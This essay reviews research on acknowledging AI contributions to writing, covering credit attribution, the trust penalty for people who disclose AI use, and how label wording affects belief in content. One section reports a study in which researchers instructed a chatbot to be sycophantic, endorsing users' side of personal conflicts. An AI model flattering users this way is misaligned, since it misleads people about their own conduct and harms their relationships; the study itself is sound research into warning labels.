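People think some AI contributions deserve acknowledgment. In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (2025), He, Houde and Weisz surveyed 155 knowledge workers about writing with a partner. The credit they gave depended on the type and amount of the contribution and on who had taken the initiative. An AI consistently got less credit than a human partner for an equivalent contribution. Participants still felt it was important to disclose the AI's involvement, apparently to inform readers rather than to reward the AI as they would a colleague.

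Writers often fail to do even that. In 2024, Draxler and colleagues described an "AI ghostwriter effect" after two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people used an AI to generate personalized texts. Participants did not feel that they owned the AI's text or were its authors, but they did not publicly name the AI as the author. The more influence they had over a text, the more they felt it was theirs. Personalizing the text did not change the effect, whereas observers in the four-country study gave more credit to users of a personalized model. According to Fang and colleagues' summary of the findings, writers were less likely to acknowledge an AI's contribution than a human collaborator's.

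Their own experiment gave 727 people descriptions of AI-assisted writing from either a reader's or a writer's point of view and asked whether the writer needed to disclose the AI. Those given the reader's point of view were more likely to say yes. Participants also considered disclosure more necessary when the writer could not have produced the text alone and when much of the AI's output went straight into the final version. The writer's effort made no significant difference, although people often assume that low effort is the main reason to disclose AI use.

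Intentionality, meaning how deliberately the writer steered the AI, had a surprising effect. When the writer let the AI take the lead, readers thought disclosure was more necessary, but writers thought it was less necessary. Writers may therefore be least inclined to mention the AI when readers would most like to know, which is also when "coauthor" would be most accurate. Fear of the trust penalty probably adds to writers' reluctance, but it doesn't obviously explain why their views and readers' views shift in opposite directions.

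### What the word "coauthor" might change

No experiment appears to have randomly assigned readers to see an AI called a "coauthor" rather than a "tool" or "assistant" while keeping everything else the same. The closest evidence on a single noun is that calling an AI a "teammate" makes it seem slightly more like an agent than calling it a "tool" does. The art experiment suggests that people hold the human who used an AI less responsible when the AI is presented as an independent creator, but it also changed what the AI did. The studies of credit also varied facts about the writing.

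The best guess from these results is that "written with an AI coauthor" would reduce the analyst's credit for a good memo more than it would reduce her blame for a bad one. The AI would probably not gain all the credit she lost, because the knowledge workers gave it so little for the same contribution. The guess about blame is less certain. "Coauthor" might suggest that somebody else shared the duty to check the figures, but it might just as easily annoy a reader who knows that journals refuse AI authors and suspects the analyst of using one to avoid blame.

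Much of any effect would be an information effect, because "coauthor" implies a substantial contribution and "tool" doesn't. An experiment that isolated the word would also have to tell half the readers that the memo was excellent and the other half that it contained the wrong figure. The asymmetry predicts that

credit("tool") − credit("coauthor") > blame("tool") − blame("coauthor").

Running the experiment with researchers as well as the general public would help, because the formal meaning of authorship may not matter much to people who have never submitted a paper.

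### A proof whose main ideas came from an AI

On November 23, 2026, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without making random choices, which had been an open problem for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI", the model 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers carefully verified the work, then simplified and clarified it.

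This is a very strong case for naming an AI's share in full. Without that statement, readers would credit three people with an insight that everyone else had missed, including Aaronson's wife, Dana, who spent about two years on the problem. If a human colleague had supplied the main ideas, leaving that colleague off the byline would have been a scandal. Employers and funders use authorship to compare researchers, so overstating the human share is unfair to other researchers, even if the AI has no interest in being thanked.

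One philosophical account of credit supports giving the AI a large share. Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2024), in *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs*, argue that looking for a single creator is misleading, because creation with AI is collective and credit comes in degrees. They ask how different the result would be without a given contribution, who could have steered the result, and who supplied what was original in it. A pencil does badly on such tests, but an AI system can do well enough to count as a co-creator. Judging by the account of the researchers who used it, Astra would do very well on originality, and they might have had no result without it.

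Khosrowi and colleagues developed these tests mainly for images and don't say how to divide credit. They think developers are usually not co-creators of a particular output, though developers are responsible for a system's general tendencies. The people whose work went into the training data may have a stronger claim to credit. A byline with "Astra" on it would leave them out and would mostly advertise the company that makes the model.

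The best reply to the case for an AI coauthor is that a written statement can describe credit more accurately than a byline. ICMJE notes that authorship doesn't tell readers what someone contributed, and strongly encourages journals to publish each person's contributions. If the paper had listed Astra as a fourth author, readers might have assumed that it did a quarter of the work, or ran some calculations. The actual statement credits Astra with the main ideas and leaves three people responsible for any mistakes.

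Other theory papers from the same month divide the credit more finely than the word "coauthor" could. *A Tight Superlinear Lower Bound on the Sketching Dimension of Weighted Spectral Sparsification* (2026) credits GPT-6 Astra with discovering the proof, which the authors simplified in long exchanges with the model and then verified and rewrote. In *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026), the authors had the original proof, the model found a connection to an existing theorem that helped extend it, and the authors completely rewrote the model's first version of another argument. *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) reports that the author proved a special case of one result and GPT-6 Astra extended it to all networks. The same statement credits a human colleague, Paweł Gawrychowski, with a remark that led to another part of the work.

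These statements describe the AI as carrying out particular steps. That wording is accurate here, and replacing it with "we used an AI tool" would credit the humans with ideas they say they didn't have. It doesn't remove the humans' responsibility, because the same statements describe who checked or rewrote what.

A weakness of the reply is that citations and CVs list the authors but leave out the paragraph about AI, so many people will know the spanning tree algorithm only by three human names. Putting the AI on the byline would fix that, much as some coding tools tag an AI as co-author of each change they make to a program. But it would also imply that the AI is answerable for the work. It would be better for the citation record to include a short note on the AI's contributions.

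The spanning tree paper also raises doubts about what qualifies the humans as authors. They clearly drafted, approved and stand behind the paper, but the ICMJE conditions, which were written for medicine, also require a substantial contribution to its conception, design or analysis. Verifying and simplifying a difficult proof can reasonably count as analysis. Levy's third option, under which authors answer only for their own contribution, leads to the stranger result that the main ideas have no author. They came from the AI, which can't answer for them, rather than from the humans who do.

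AI is taking on more of the verification too. The paper on minimum cuts relied mainly on Claude Opus 5.5 to translate the work into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and used GPT-6 Astra to review the code. If that becomes normal, a byline will increasingly identify who is responsible for a result, and readers will have to look at the disclosure to learn who thought of it.

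## Trust in the person who discloses AI use

A council member could think the analyst deserves little praise for a memo that an AI drafted and still trust her with next year's budget. Trust here means a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions. Researchers measure it by asking, for example, whether you would give someone a critical task if you couldn't monitor them.

Readers can also trust a writer less without thinking less of the text. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Rae in which readers trusted the quality of a text just as much when a label said its creator had used AI, but considered the creator less qualified. The trust penalty is the drop in trust in someone who discloses AI use, compared with someone who says nothing about AI.

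### Thirteen experiments

The main evidence that disclosing AI use reduces trust comes from *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In every experiment, people trusted the discloser less than someone who did not mention AI. The disclosers were supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts, creative workers and organizations such as investment funds. The tasks included routine emails, application letters, tax refund estimates and graphic design, according to *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, an article Schilke and Reimann wrote for EGADE, a Mexican business school.

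*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), a university news article, gives figures for three of the drops in trust. Students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 percent less when ads disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less when the designers disclosed it.

Glessmer (2025), a university teacher who summarized the paper, notes that students trusted the professor less for using AI than for having a teaching assistant do the grading, so delegation alone doesn't fully explain the loss of trust. Distrust of algorithms doesn't fully explain it either, because people trusted a person who used AI even less than an AI that did the same task by itself. Schilke and Reimann attribute this second result to readers' uncertainty about which parts of the work the person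 did.

In the pooled experiments, the trust penalty was smaller among people who liked technology and among those who thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear in either group. Being familiar with AI or using it often made no detectable difference, so people who often use AI themselves apparently still penalize others for using it.

### From an unusual practice to distrust

Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to a loss of legitimacy (the perception that someone's conduct is proper for the setting). Unless told otherwise, readers normally assume that a professional used her own judgment to do the work. An analyst who discloses that an AI drafted her memo draws attention to a departure from that assumption. Three of the 13 experiments tested this explanation and supported it.

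*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, breaks the process into steps. First, readers quickly sense that the AI use is not typical. This makes them think harder about whether the person is committed to the job and whether the work is authentic, meaning it reflects the person's own judgment and values. Any doubts then reduce trust. If the theory is right, this loss of trust should fade as AI use becomes ordinary, because readers will no longer see anything unusual that leads them to question the person's commitment or the work's authenticity.

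In one experiment, 94 people imagined working in a warehouse where the managing director had written a notice firing a coworker. Half saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT. The others saw only a loading wheel, with no mention of AI. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 among those who saw that he had used ChatGPT and 2.81 among the others, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

The evidence for how disclosure lowers trust is weaker. Trust fell by 0.43 points in total, but in separate analyses, lower perceived commitment accounted for a drop of 0.63 points and lower perceived authenticity for a drop of 0.52. For commitment, that leaves a direct effect of −0.43 − (−0.63) = +0.20.

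Taken literally, the results suggest that among people who thought the director equally committed, those who saw the disclosure trusted him slightly more, perhaps because they valued his candor. But this split is as uncertain as the one for the "teammate" label, since the researchers randomly assigned only the disclosure. They also acknowledge that they can't be sure of the order of the steps.

They had chosen the steps partly from written interviews about a manager who used ChatGPT to screen job applicants. The analysis left out the 54 of 130 people who had no concerns about whether this was appropriate. The questions also suggested some of the answers. One defined moral legitimacy as doing the right thing and being sincere, and unsurprisingly, many replies were about sincerity.

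### Gentler ways to say it

Schilke and Reimann tested whether a softer disclosure would prevent the loss of trust. In one version, the discloser said they had used AI only for proofreading, and in another, that a human had reviewed the AI's output. According to Ober, trust fell in all cases. It also fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. In a passage that Glessmer quotes, Schilke and Reimann argue that calling AI "a mere tool" won't help either, because concerns persist "regardless of how it is labeled".

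These two softer versions tell readers that AI proofread the work rather than drafting it, or that a human reviewed it. Both facts are favorable, yet people still trusted the discloser less. Replacing "assistant" with "tool" gives readers much less information, so it is unlikely to prevent the loss of trust. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes something similar among news audiences, who reacted more strongly to learning of AI use than to explanations of how humans had checked it.

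However, the experiments compared disclosure with silence, not with a blunter disclosure, so they don't show that every disclosure reduces trust equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers trust the analyst at 70 out of 100 if she says nothing, at 66 if she says that AI proofread the memo and at 55 if she writes "AI-generated". Both disclosures reduce trust, as the experiments found, but the second reduces it almost four times as much.

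### When readers learn how much the AI wrote

In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether the loss of trust depends on the AI's share of the writing. Their 261 Japanese participants read texts such as a gratitude letter, an encyclopedia entry and a passage from a novel, and rated each fictitious author. They then learned what percentage of the text, from 0 to 100, AI had generated or edited, saw those sentences highlighted and rated the author again. Asking the same questions twice may have encouraged people to change their answers, but this effect largely cancels out in comparisons between percentages.

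Trust fell more when the AI's stated share was larger. It also fell 2 points more for letters and emails than for descriptive texts, on a scale that spans 36 points. Ratings of how caring the author seemed fell 3 points more for letters and emails, but ratings of the author's competence fell less for them than for descriptive texts. One participant objected to even a little AI in an apology letter because it raised doubts about the writer's sincerity.

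Readers who rated their own AI skills more highly tended to react less negatively. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that frequent AI users penalize disclosers as much as other people do, since a person can use AI every day without being good at recognizing it. The study also extends the evidence to a new country, because the disclosure experiments that *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reviews all used American, Dutch or British samples.

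Nakano and colleagues conclude that disclosure does less harm where readers can still see human effort. They base this on participants' comments. In 103 of them, readers complained that the author had made too little effort or had left too much to the AI. About three-quarters of these complaints concerned texts with a stated AI share of at least 50 percent, although such texts made up only 55 percent of the total. The researchers did not vary effort separately from the AI's share, so they can't say whether a writer who used AI for half the text would keep more trust by visibly working hard.

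"Softer wording does not prevent the penalty" and "visible human effort helps" can both be true. As a rough model, write

loss of trust = a + b × AI's share,

where a is the cost of mentioning AI at all and b is how much the cost grows with the AI's part in the work. Schilke and Reimann's softer disclosures suggest that a is above zero, and the Japanese study suggests that b is too. A smaller share reduces the loss without removing it.

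Visible effort therefore helps mainly because it changes what readers believe each party did. An honest writer can't get this benefit through wording alone. The analyst who skimmed the draft can't truthfully write that AI only proofread the memo or that she checked the figures.

A dishonest writer could gain trust by understating the AI's role. In the Japanese study, an AI wrote almost all of each text, including those that participants believed a human had mostly written, and trust depended on the stated percentage. A detailed disclosure gives readers more information than a role label does, but it also gives the writer more to lie about, and readers of a finished text usually can't check whether it's true.

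### A work email with no detectable penalty

The most encouraging result for disclosers comes from Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, a preregistered experiment from 2026. Participants read a message in favor of remote work by someone called JT, either as a work email or as a social media post. They then learned that JT had written it without AI, that JT had partly written it and used an AI tool "to refine and present their thoughts", or that an AI had written it alone. The 547 people who could correctly recall who had written it rated JT's trustworthiness from 1 to 7:

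| Who wrote it | Social media post | Work email |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.59 | 5.53 |
| JT with AI help | 4.80 | 5.38 |
| AI alone | 4.15 | 4.11 |

On social media, disclosing even AI help lowered trust in JT by 0.79 points. In the work email, it lowered trust by 0.15 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for the email, based on the published averages and spreads, runs from a gain of about 0.1 points to a loss of about 0.4. A modest loss is possible, but one as large as on social media is not plausible.

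This is hard to reconcile with the claim that no wording prevents the penalty. The description of JT's AI use may have helped, since it presents JT as the one doing the work, the AI as a tool and the thoughts as JT's own. But it also describes a limited use of AI, and the same description did not protect JT on social media. The more likely explanation is that people already accept AI help with a routine work email, which is a very different kind of message from a notice firing someone. That would fit the legitimacy theory, under which an ordinary practice doesn't raise suspicion.

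The parks memo is more like the work email than a letter of thanks. But JT was giving an opinion, whereas the council relies on the analyst for figures, and she let the AI do most of the drafting. She would be somewhere between the second and third rows of the table.

People also fail to predict how they will react to AI disclosures. Sahebi and colleagues' participants rated the importance of disclosing AI use at 5.40 out of 7. Their answers averaged 4.17 when they were asked how a disclosure would affect their view of a text, very close to the neutral midpoint of 4. An organization that surveys its clients before introducing a disclosure policy could therefore wrongly conclude that disclosure will do no harm.

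### Is silence a fair comparison?

A critic could object that comparing disclosure with silence exaggerates the loss of trust from disclosing. If readers already suspect that most people use AI, they also suspect a writer who says nothing, and disclosure only confirms what they thought.

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested what readers assume when nobody mentions AI. They showed 647 Americans a message from a person called Alex, such as a job application or a note of thanks. Some then learned that Alex had written every word, and others that AI had generated all of it. A third group read that it could be either, and a fourth received no information about AI. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, including trustworthiness and sincerity, which the researchers combined into a standardized score:

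| What readers learned | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| AI generated it | −0.94 |

Readers judged Alex as favorably when they were told nothing about AI as when they were told that no AI was involved, even though 46 percent of them had used AI for their own messages in the previous two weeks.

The researchers' model of uncertainty also shows when the critic would be right. Let s be the probability that readers give to AI use when a writer says nothing, H their impression of someone who wrote the message herself and A their impression of someone who had AI generate it. Their impression of the silent writer should then be (1 − s) × H + s × A. Subtracting A gives the penalty for disclosing:

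penalty = (1 − s) × (H − A).

In this experiment H − A was 1.33, which is the penalty if readers suspect nothing. The penalty falls to 0.67 if they think AI use is as likely as not, and to 0.13 if they are 90 percent sure of it. The third group's ratings imply that they put the probability of AI use at only about 19 percent.

Zhu and Molnar collected their data in November 2024, and suspicion has probably grown since. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) studies Amazon reviews in which readers suspect AI use without being prompted by a label. Disclosure could raise trust among readers who are already suspicious. Akpinar and colleagues asked 69 people with machine-learning expertise to rate research abstracts on a scale from −2 to 2. Estimated trust in AI-edited abstracts was 0.83 among those who knew how the abstracts had been produced and 0.28 among those who had to guess. For human-written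 abstracts, the estimates were 0.78 and 0.38, and for fully AI-generated ones, the two groups hardly differed. Readers may have been relieved to learn that a human had written at least the original version.

That study was small, and it measured trust in abstracts and the research behind them, not in a named person. Its published significance tests also compare each average with zero instead of comparing the two groups. The study is a reason to expect smaller penalties among suspicious experts, but it doesn't overturn the findings of the larger experiments.

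Schilke and Reimann answer the objection more directly, reporting that the penalty persisted whether or not people already knew about the AI's involvement. Under the formula, a reader who is already certain of AI use should not react to a disclosure. If she does, the disclosure must do more than inform her. It may make her think about something she knew but had not considered, as EGADE's article suggests. Zhu and Molnar's results support this, because just raising the possibility of AI use lowered impressions of Alex from 0.43 to 0.13 without giving readers new facts about what Alex had done.

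The objection is therefore right that the size of the penalty depends on what readers assume and may have shrunk since these experiments. But silence is still the fair comparison for someone deciding whether to disclose, because she would otherwise stay silent.

### The cost of being found out

Schilke and Reimann found that AI users lost the most trust when a third party exposed them, for example by running an AI detector. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), a University of Arizona article by the same researchers, therefore suggests that being upfront may be the better policy.

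Whether it is depends on the chance of exposure. Let S be trust in someone who stays silent and is never found out, D trust in someone who discloses, and E trust in someone whom others expose. If q is the chance of exposure, silence preserves more trust on average whenever

q < (S − D) / (S − E).

Suppose S is 70 and D is 56, a 20 percent drop like the one for graphic designers. Suppose also that exposure lowers trust by twice as much, so E is 42. The threshold is then 14/28, or 50 percent, so a writer who cared only about trust would disclose only if she thought others were more likely than not to find out. The figure for exposure is invented, and a larger loss from exposure would lower the threshold. If E were 14, for example, the threshold would be 25 percent.

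The chance of exposure also depends on whether the work contains errors. Nobody is likely to investigate who drafted an accurate parks memo. But if a figure is wrong, someone will ask where it came from, and the analyst may have to explain both the error and why she didn't disclose using AI. So if she is concerned for her reputation, she has more reason to disclose the less she has checked the draft.

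## How the wording of a content label changes belief in the content

Content labels are the wording most likely to affect whether a council member believes the analyst's figures, because they describe the text and often don't mention a writer. Most experiments on them use news, where readers usually know the outlet but not who wrote the story.

### Three labels on a fashion story

The most direct comparison of label words comes from Merle, Schneider and Krueger (2026), in *Are all uses of AI created equal?*. They showed 415 American adults the same short story about a clothing trend at an international fashion show. It appeared either as a Reuters article or as a post on the blog of a company called Big Valley Marketing. Next to the headline was the label "AI-influenced", "AI-assisted" or "AI-generated". Participants rated from 1 to 7 how believable, accurate and authentic the message was:

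| Label | Belief in the message |
|---|---|
| AI-influenced | 5.03 |
| AI-assisted | 4.41 |
| AI-generated | 3.85 |

Each step down is about 0.6 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3. The gap between the top and the bottom is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is larger than the effect of agentive verbs on blame for the restaurant fire.

Participants also rated the source on qualities such as honesty, reliability and expertise. The label made no reliable difference to these ratings (p = 0.20), but the outlet did, with Reuters averaging 5.21 and the blog 4.61. The label apparently lowered readers' opinion of the text but not of the publisher. People who disclose AI use do lose trust, but one label on a fashion story is unlikely to change a news agency's reputation.

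How well participants thought they understood AI did not predict their trust in the source either. The limited role of AI literacy surprised the researchers, according to Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure on Perception of News*.

### What the footnote told readers

These results can't be attributed to wording alone, because every version of the story had a footnote, adapted from Reuters' guidelines, that explained the labels. Merle and colleagues point out that the three terms describe different editorial practices. "AI-influenced" implies that a human author stayed in control, while "AI-generated" implies that the AI was the main author. A reader who believed the "AI-generated" story less may have been responding sensibly to the footnote's information about how the story was made, rather than to the label's wording.

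The footnote may also have widened the gap by mentioning all three terms. Readers whose story was labeled "AI-generated" could see that the other two labels were milder. Newspaper readers normally see one label and no list, so they have less reason to think "assisted" is worse than "influenced". But the footnote's definition of "AI-generated" included some human editing, and the researchers suspect that this narrowed the gap.

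An identical footnote under every label would have isolated the effect of the words.

The researchers excluded 85 of the 500 people they recruited, 53 because they could not correctly recall the label and 33 because they misidentified the format (one person did both). They excluded similar shares from each version, so the exclusions probably didn't create the pattern. But the averages come from people who correctly recalled the label, and the effect across all readers must be smaller if some overlook it.

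No group read the story without a label, so the experiment can't show whether "AI-influenced" reduces belief, leaves it unchanged or even raises it. The researchers conclude that this label seems best suited to preserving belief in a message, but that holds only in comparison with the other two labels. They also stress that the label should describe what actually happened. More belief is not always better, because the content may be wrong. The parks memo contains a wrong figure, and an analyst who let a model draft it and then called it "AI-influenced" would be encouraging the council to believe that figure.

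### What people take "AI-generated" to mean

Without a footnote, readers have to interpret a label themselves, and many seem to assume its most extreme meaning. The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as "AI-generated"* describes two experiments at the University of Zurich with nearly 2,000 participants. The label made people rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false, and even when a human had written them. The researchers think this happened because people took "AI-generated" to mean that an AI had written the whole article by itself.

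If that is right, much of the drop in belief comes from a mistaken inference that a more precise label could correct. The label also lowered belief in both accurate and false headlines, so relying on it did not make readers better at telling them apart.

The best estimate of how much a label reduces belief, compared with no label, comes from Britain. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) surveyed 3,861 adults chosen at random from postal addresses, whereas most studies of labels use volunteers from online panels. Participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need. For half of them, the article ended with a small "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

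The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or about 4 percent of the scale's range. It also slightly reduced interest in learning more about the policy, but had no detectable effect on support for it or on general concern about misinformation online.

Wang and colleagues also varied what people read before the article. Half first saw a short, neutral passage explaining that generative AI can write like a human and that news media had begun to use it. The researchers expected the passage to make the label more damaging, but it reduced the damage by 0.16 points. Since the groups were of similar size, the averages imply a loss of about 0.24 points without the passage and 0.08 with it. The researchers suggest that the passage may have made AI writing seem more normal, which fits the idea that disclosure reduces trust less when readers consider the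 AI use ordinary. The result means that a label's effect depends partly on text outside the label. The survey took place in mid-2024, when about half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so the 0.24-point figure may be out of date.

### When an "expert AI model" is as persuasive as a human

A label can make a text seem less accurate without making it less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message of about 100 words on one of four policy questions, such as whether colleges should pay athletes a salary. An AI wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. Some participants were told that the author was "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", some were told that it was a human policy expert,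 and the rest were told nothing about the author. Participants rated their agreement with the policy position from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

| Stated author | Gain in agreement | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.4 | 63.5 |
| Human policy expert | 10.7 | 64.8 |
| Not stated | 9.4 | 63.9 |

None of these differences was significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of the AI label on agreement, compared with no label, ran from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 2.0, so a large effect is implausible. Inattention doesn't explain the result, since about 95 percent of the people who saw the AI label believed it. They had also been asked to choose one of ten numbered AI models, which made the label hard to miss.

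The AI label may reduce agreement slightly compared with the human label. When the researchers excluded people who had not believed their label, agreement was 1.8 points higher for the human expert, just short of statistical significance. Older participants also reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one. But a publisher of AI text chooses between the AI label and no label, and the difference between those two was close to zero.

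This may be partly because many people suspected AI even without a label. In the group that learned nothing about the author, 31 percent thought an AI had written the message, 39 percent thought a human had, and the rest were unsure.

The flattering wording, "expert" and "trained in U.S. policy", may also have helped. Few newspapers would describe their software that way. In the British survey, perceived accuracy fell by 4 percent of the scale. The intervals here make a loss of more than about 3 percent unlikely, so the difference is probably not due to chance alone. The flattering label is one possible explanation, but the studies also differed in country, topic and sample. Gallegos and colleagues did not include a plain "AI-generated" label, which would have shown whether the flattering wording mattered.

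### "Assisted" and "generated" after people have read the article

*Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News* (Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues, 2024) found no difference between the two most common labels, but this result is easy to misread. In the study, 599 people in German-speaking Switzerland read two excerpts about Swiss politics. They saw either the public broadcaster's original text, a version ChatGPT rewrote, or a version ChatGPT generated from only the headline and opening summary.

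Participants rated the excerpts' credibility, readability and expertise before they learned how the excerpts had been produced. The ratings for the AI's and the journalists' writing were so similar that the researchers could rule out differences of more than 0.2 points on a five-point scale. This is good evidence that readers found the AI's writing as credible as a journalist's. It doesn't show how labels affect belief, because participants hadn't seen any labels yet.

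The researchers then told participants how the excerpts had been produced and asked whether they wanted to continue reading. Compared with people who had read human-written text, those who learned that AI had assisted were 0.57 points more willing to continue, and those who learned that AI had generated the excerpts were 0.70 points more willing. The two AI groups did not differ significantly from each other. Neither was more willing than the human-written group to read AI-generated news in the future, so the researchers attribute the increase to curiosity, perhaps about whether readers could spot traces of the AI.

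The Swiss result is compatible with the fashion study, in which the label "AI-generated" lowered belief. A person can want to read on because she doubts what she has read. Gilardi and colleagues did not ask participants to rate credibility again after the disclosure, so they can't say whether credibility fell.

In an earlier Swiss survey, 55 percent of people said they would read news produced with AI assistance, but only 29 percent said they would read news produced entirely by AI. People seem to care a great deal about this distinction when they consider it in general, but it may matter less once they have a readable article in front of them.

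### A plain AI notice compared with a warning

The simplest disclosure says only that something is AI. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, a study from June 2026, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of notice on 2,610 people who were discussing a real personal conflict with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to be sycophantic, meaning that it treated whatever the person had done as reasonable and justified. Above the chat was either no banner or one of three:

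- a plain notice that read "This chatbot is AI, not human"
- a notice that the chatbot was AI and might agree with people even when they were wrong
- the same warning with a statement that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being

The plain notice had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. Both warnings reduced trust in the chatbot and its perceived objectivity by between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. But the warnings did not reliably make people less convinced that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship, though the data do not rule out a small effect on how right people felt.

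The plain notice's failure is not very surprising, since people typing to a chatbot in a study presumably already know that it is a machine. A label on a newspaper article or a budget memo often gives readers new information, so the study is weak evidence that "AI-generated" would have no effect on readers who had assumed a person wrote the text.

The results for the warnings are more informative, because the warnings gave people new information and still changed only their opinion of the chatbot. In the British survey, the label similarly lowered ratings of an article about basic income but didn't change support for the policy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning affects people's deliberate evaluation of an AI, while flattery works through the feeling of being understood, which the warnings didn't change. That explanation doesn't apply to the article, where people's existing political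 views more likely explain why the label didn't affect their support.

### One line or a paragraph

The length of a disclosure is part of its wording too. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) compared one-line and detailed disclosures in a laboratory study of news articles. A typical one-line version read "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The detailed versions used several sentences to list the tasks the AI had done, state that human editors had reviewed the article and give an email address for reporting errors.

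The researchers recruited 40 people and analyzed the answers of 34. Everyone first read four articles with no disclosure. One group then read eight more with one-line disclosures, while the other read eight more with detailed disclosures. After each article, participants rated its fairness, accuracy and freedom from bias, for a total of up to 15 points. They could also spend a token to see the article's source, and they believed that tokens were limited. After every four articles, they decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet that had published them.

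| Measure | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Tokens spent per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Prajod and colleagues conclude that detailed disclosures lower trust but one-line disclosures do not. The drop came entirely from lifestyle articles, where average trust was 9.9 without a disclosure and 9.2 with a detailed one. For political articles, average trust was almost identical with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Subscriptions fell most clearly when a detailed disclosure described heavy AI use, in which case only 22 percent would have subscribed.

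Two problems weaken this evidence. Everyone read the articles without disclosures first, so any change in later sessions could partly reflect boredom or practice. The comparison between one-line and detailed disclosures doesn't have this problem, but it involves very few people. The published subscription rates correspond to about 14 acceptances in 32 decisions for one-line disclosures and 10 in 36 for detailed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

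The increase in source-checking is also ambiguous. The researchers included it as a sign of low trust, but in interviews more people said they based their choices on interest in the topic (22) than on trust (19). Some spent a token just to see what would happen.

### Why Trusting News found the opposite

Trusting News, an American organization that helps journalists earn trust, ran a much larger experiment and found that detail helped. It showed 3,995 people one of four news stories from an invented outlet. Some saw no disclosure, and some saw a label stating that no AI had been used. The others saw a label stating that AI had been used, either alone or with up to three details, added in this order: how the outlet had used AI, that a human had reviewed the result, and why the outlet had used it.

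Confidence in the outlet was highest when there was no label or when the label said that no AI had been used. Among people who saw a label saying that AI had been used, confidence in the outlet and comfort with the label both rose with the amount of information it gave, but the added detail did not fully restore confidence.

The two studies asked different questions, one about confidence in an outlet and the other about the fairness and accuracy of an article, but their results may disagree mainly because the added information differed. Much of it was reassuring in the Trusting News experiment, while some of it in the laboratory study was not. For articles that an AI had only lightly edited, the laboratory study's one-line disclosure mentioned "an extra layer" in the editing process, while the detailed one listed help with structure, language and fact-checking. Readers of the longer text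 learned about more AI use, so they may have been reacting to that rather than to the length.

If so, whether a longer disclosure is better depends on whether the facts it adds are better or worse than what readers would otherwise have imagined. The larger experiment had over a hundred times as many participants, so its result deserves more weight for news organizations that actually review what their software writes.

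Trusting News also tested disclosures on real stories from ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland. Each disclosure invited readers to take a survey. Of those who did, 42 percent said the disclosure made them less likely to trust the story, and 30 percent said it made them more likely to. Because these readers chose to respond, they probably had stronger feelings about AI than most. The test also had no comparison group, so the percentages only show how readers thought the disclosure affected them, which they may not judge well.

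In the controlled experiments, the effect of a disclosure on trust in the outlet seemed to depend on what the AI had done. Disclosing that AI had transcribed interviews or analyzed documents lowered trust slightly but significantly. The declines for drafting stories and for summaries were not significant, and disclosing translation made practically no difference. The estimates for transcription and drafting are probably too close to tell apart, since it would be odd for readers to object more to an AI that types up interviews than to one that writes the article. The translation result came from a second experiment, with 2,008 people, which named real outlets and linked to their AI policies, so the better result may not be due to translation.

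### Readers who miss the label

A label can affect readers' beliefs only if they notice it. In the second Trusting News experiment, more than 80 percent of people said they had noticed a disclosure at the bottom of the article or in the sidebar, compared with 44 percent for one that appeared on hover, or 26 percent when the article was translated. Longer disclosures were also easier to notice than a bare statement that AI had been used.

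If people who miss a label don't react to it, then

average effect = share who notice × effect on those who notice.

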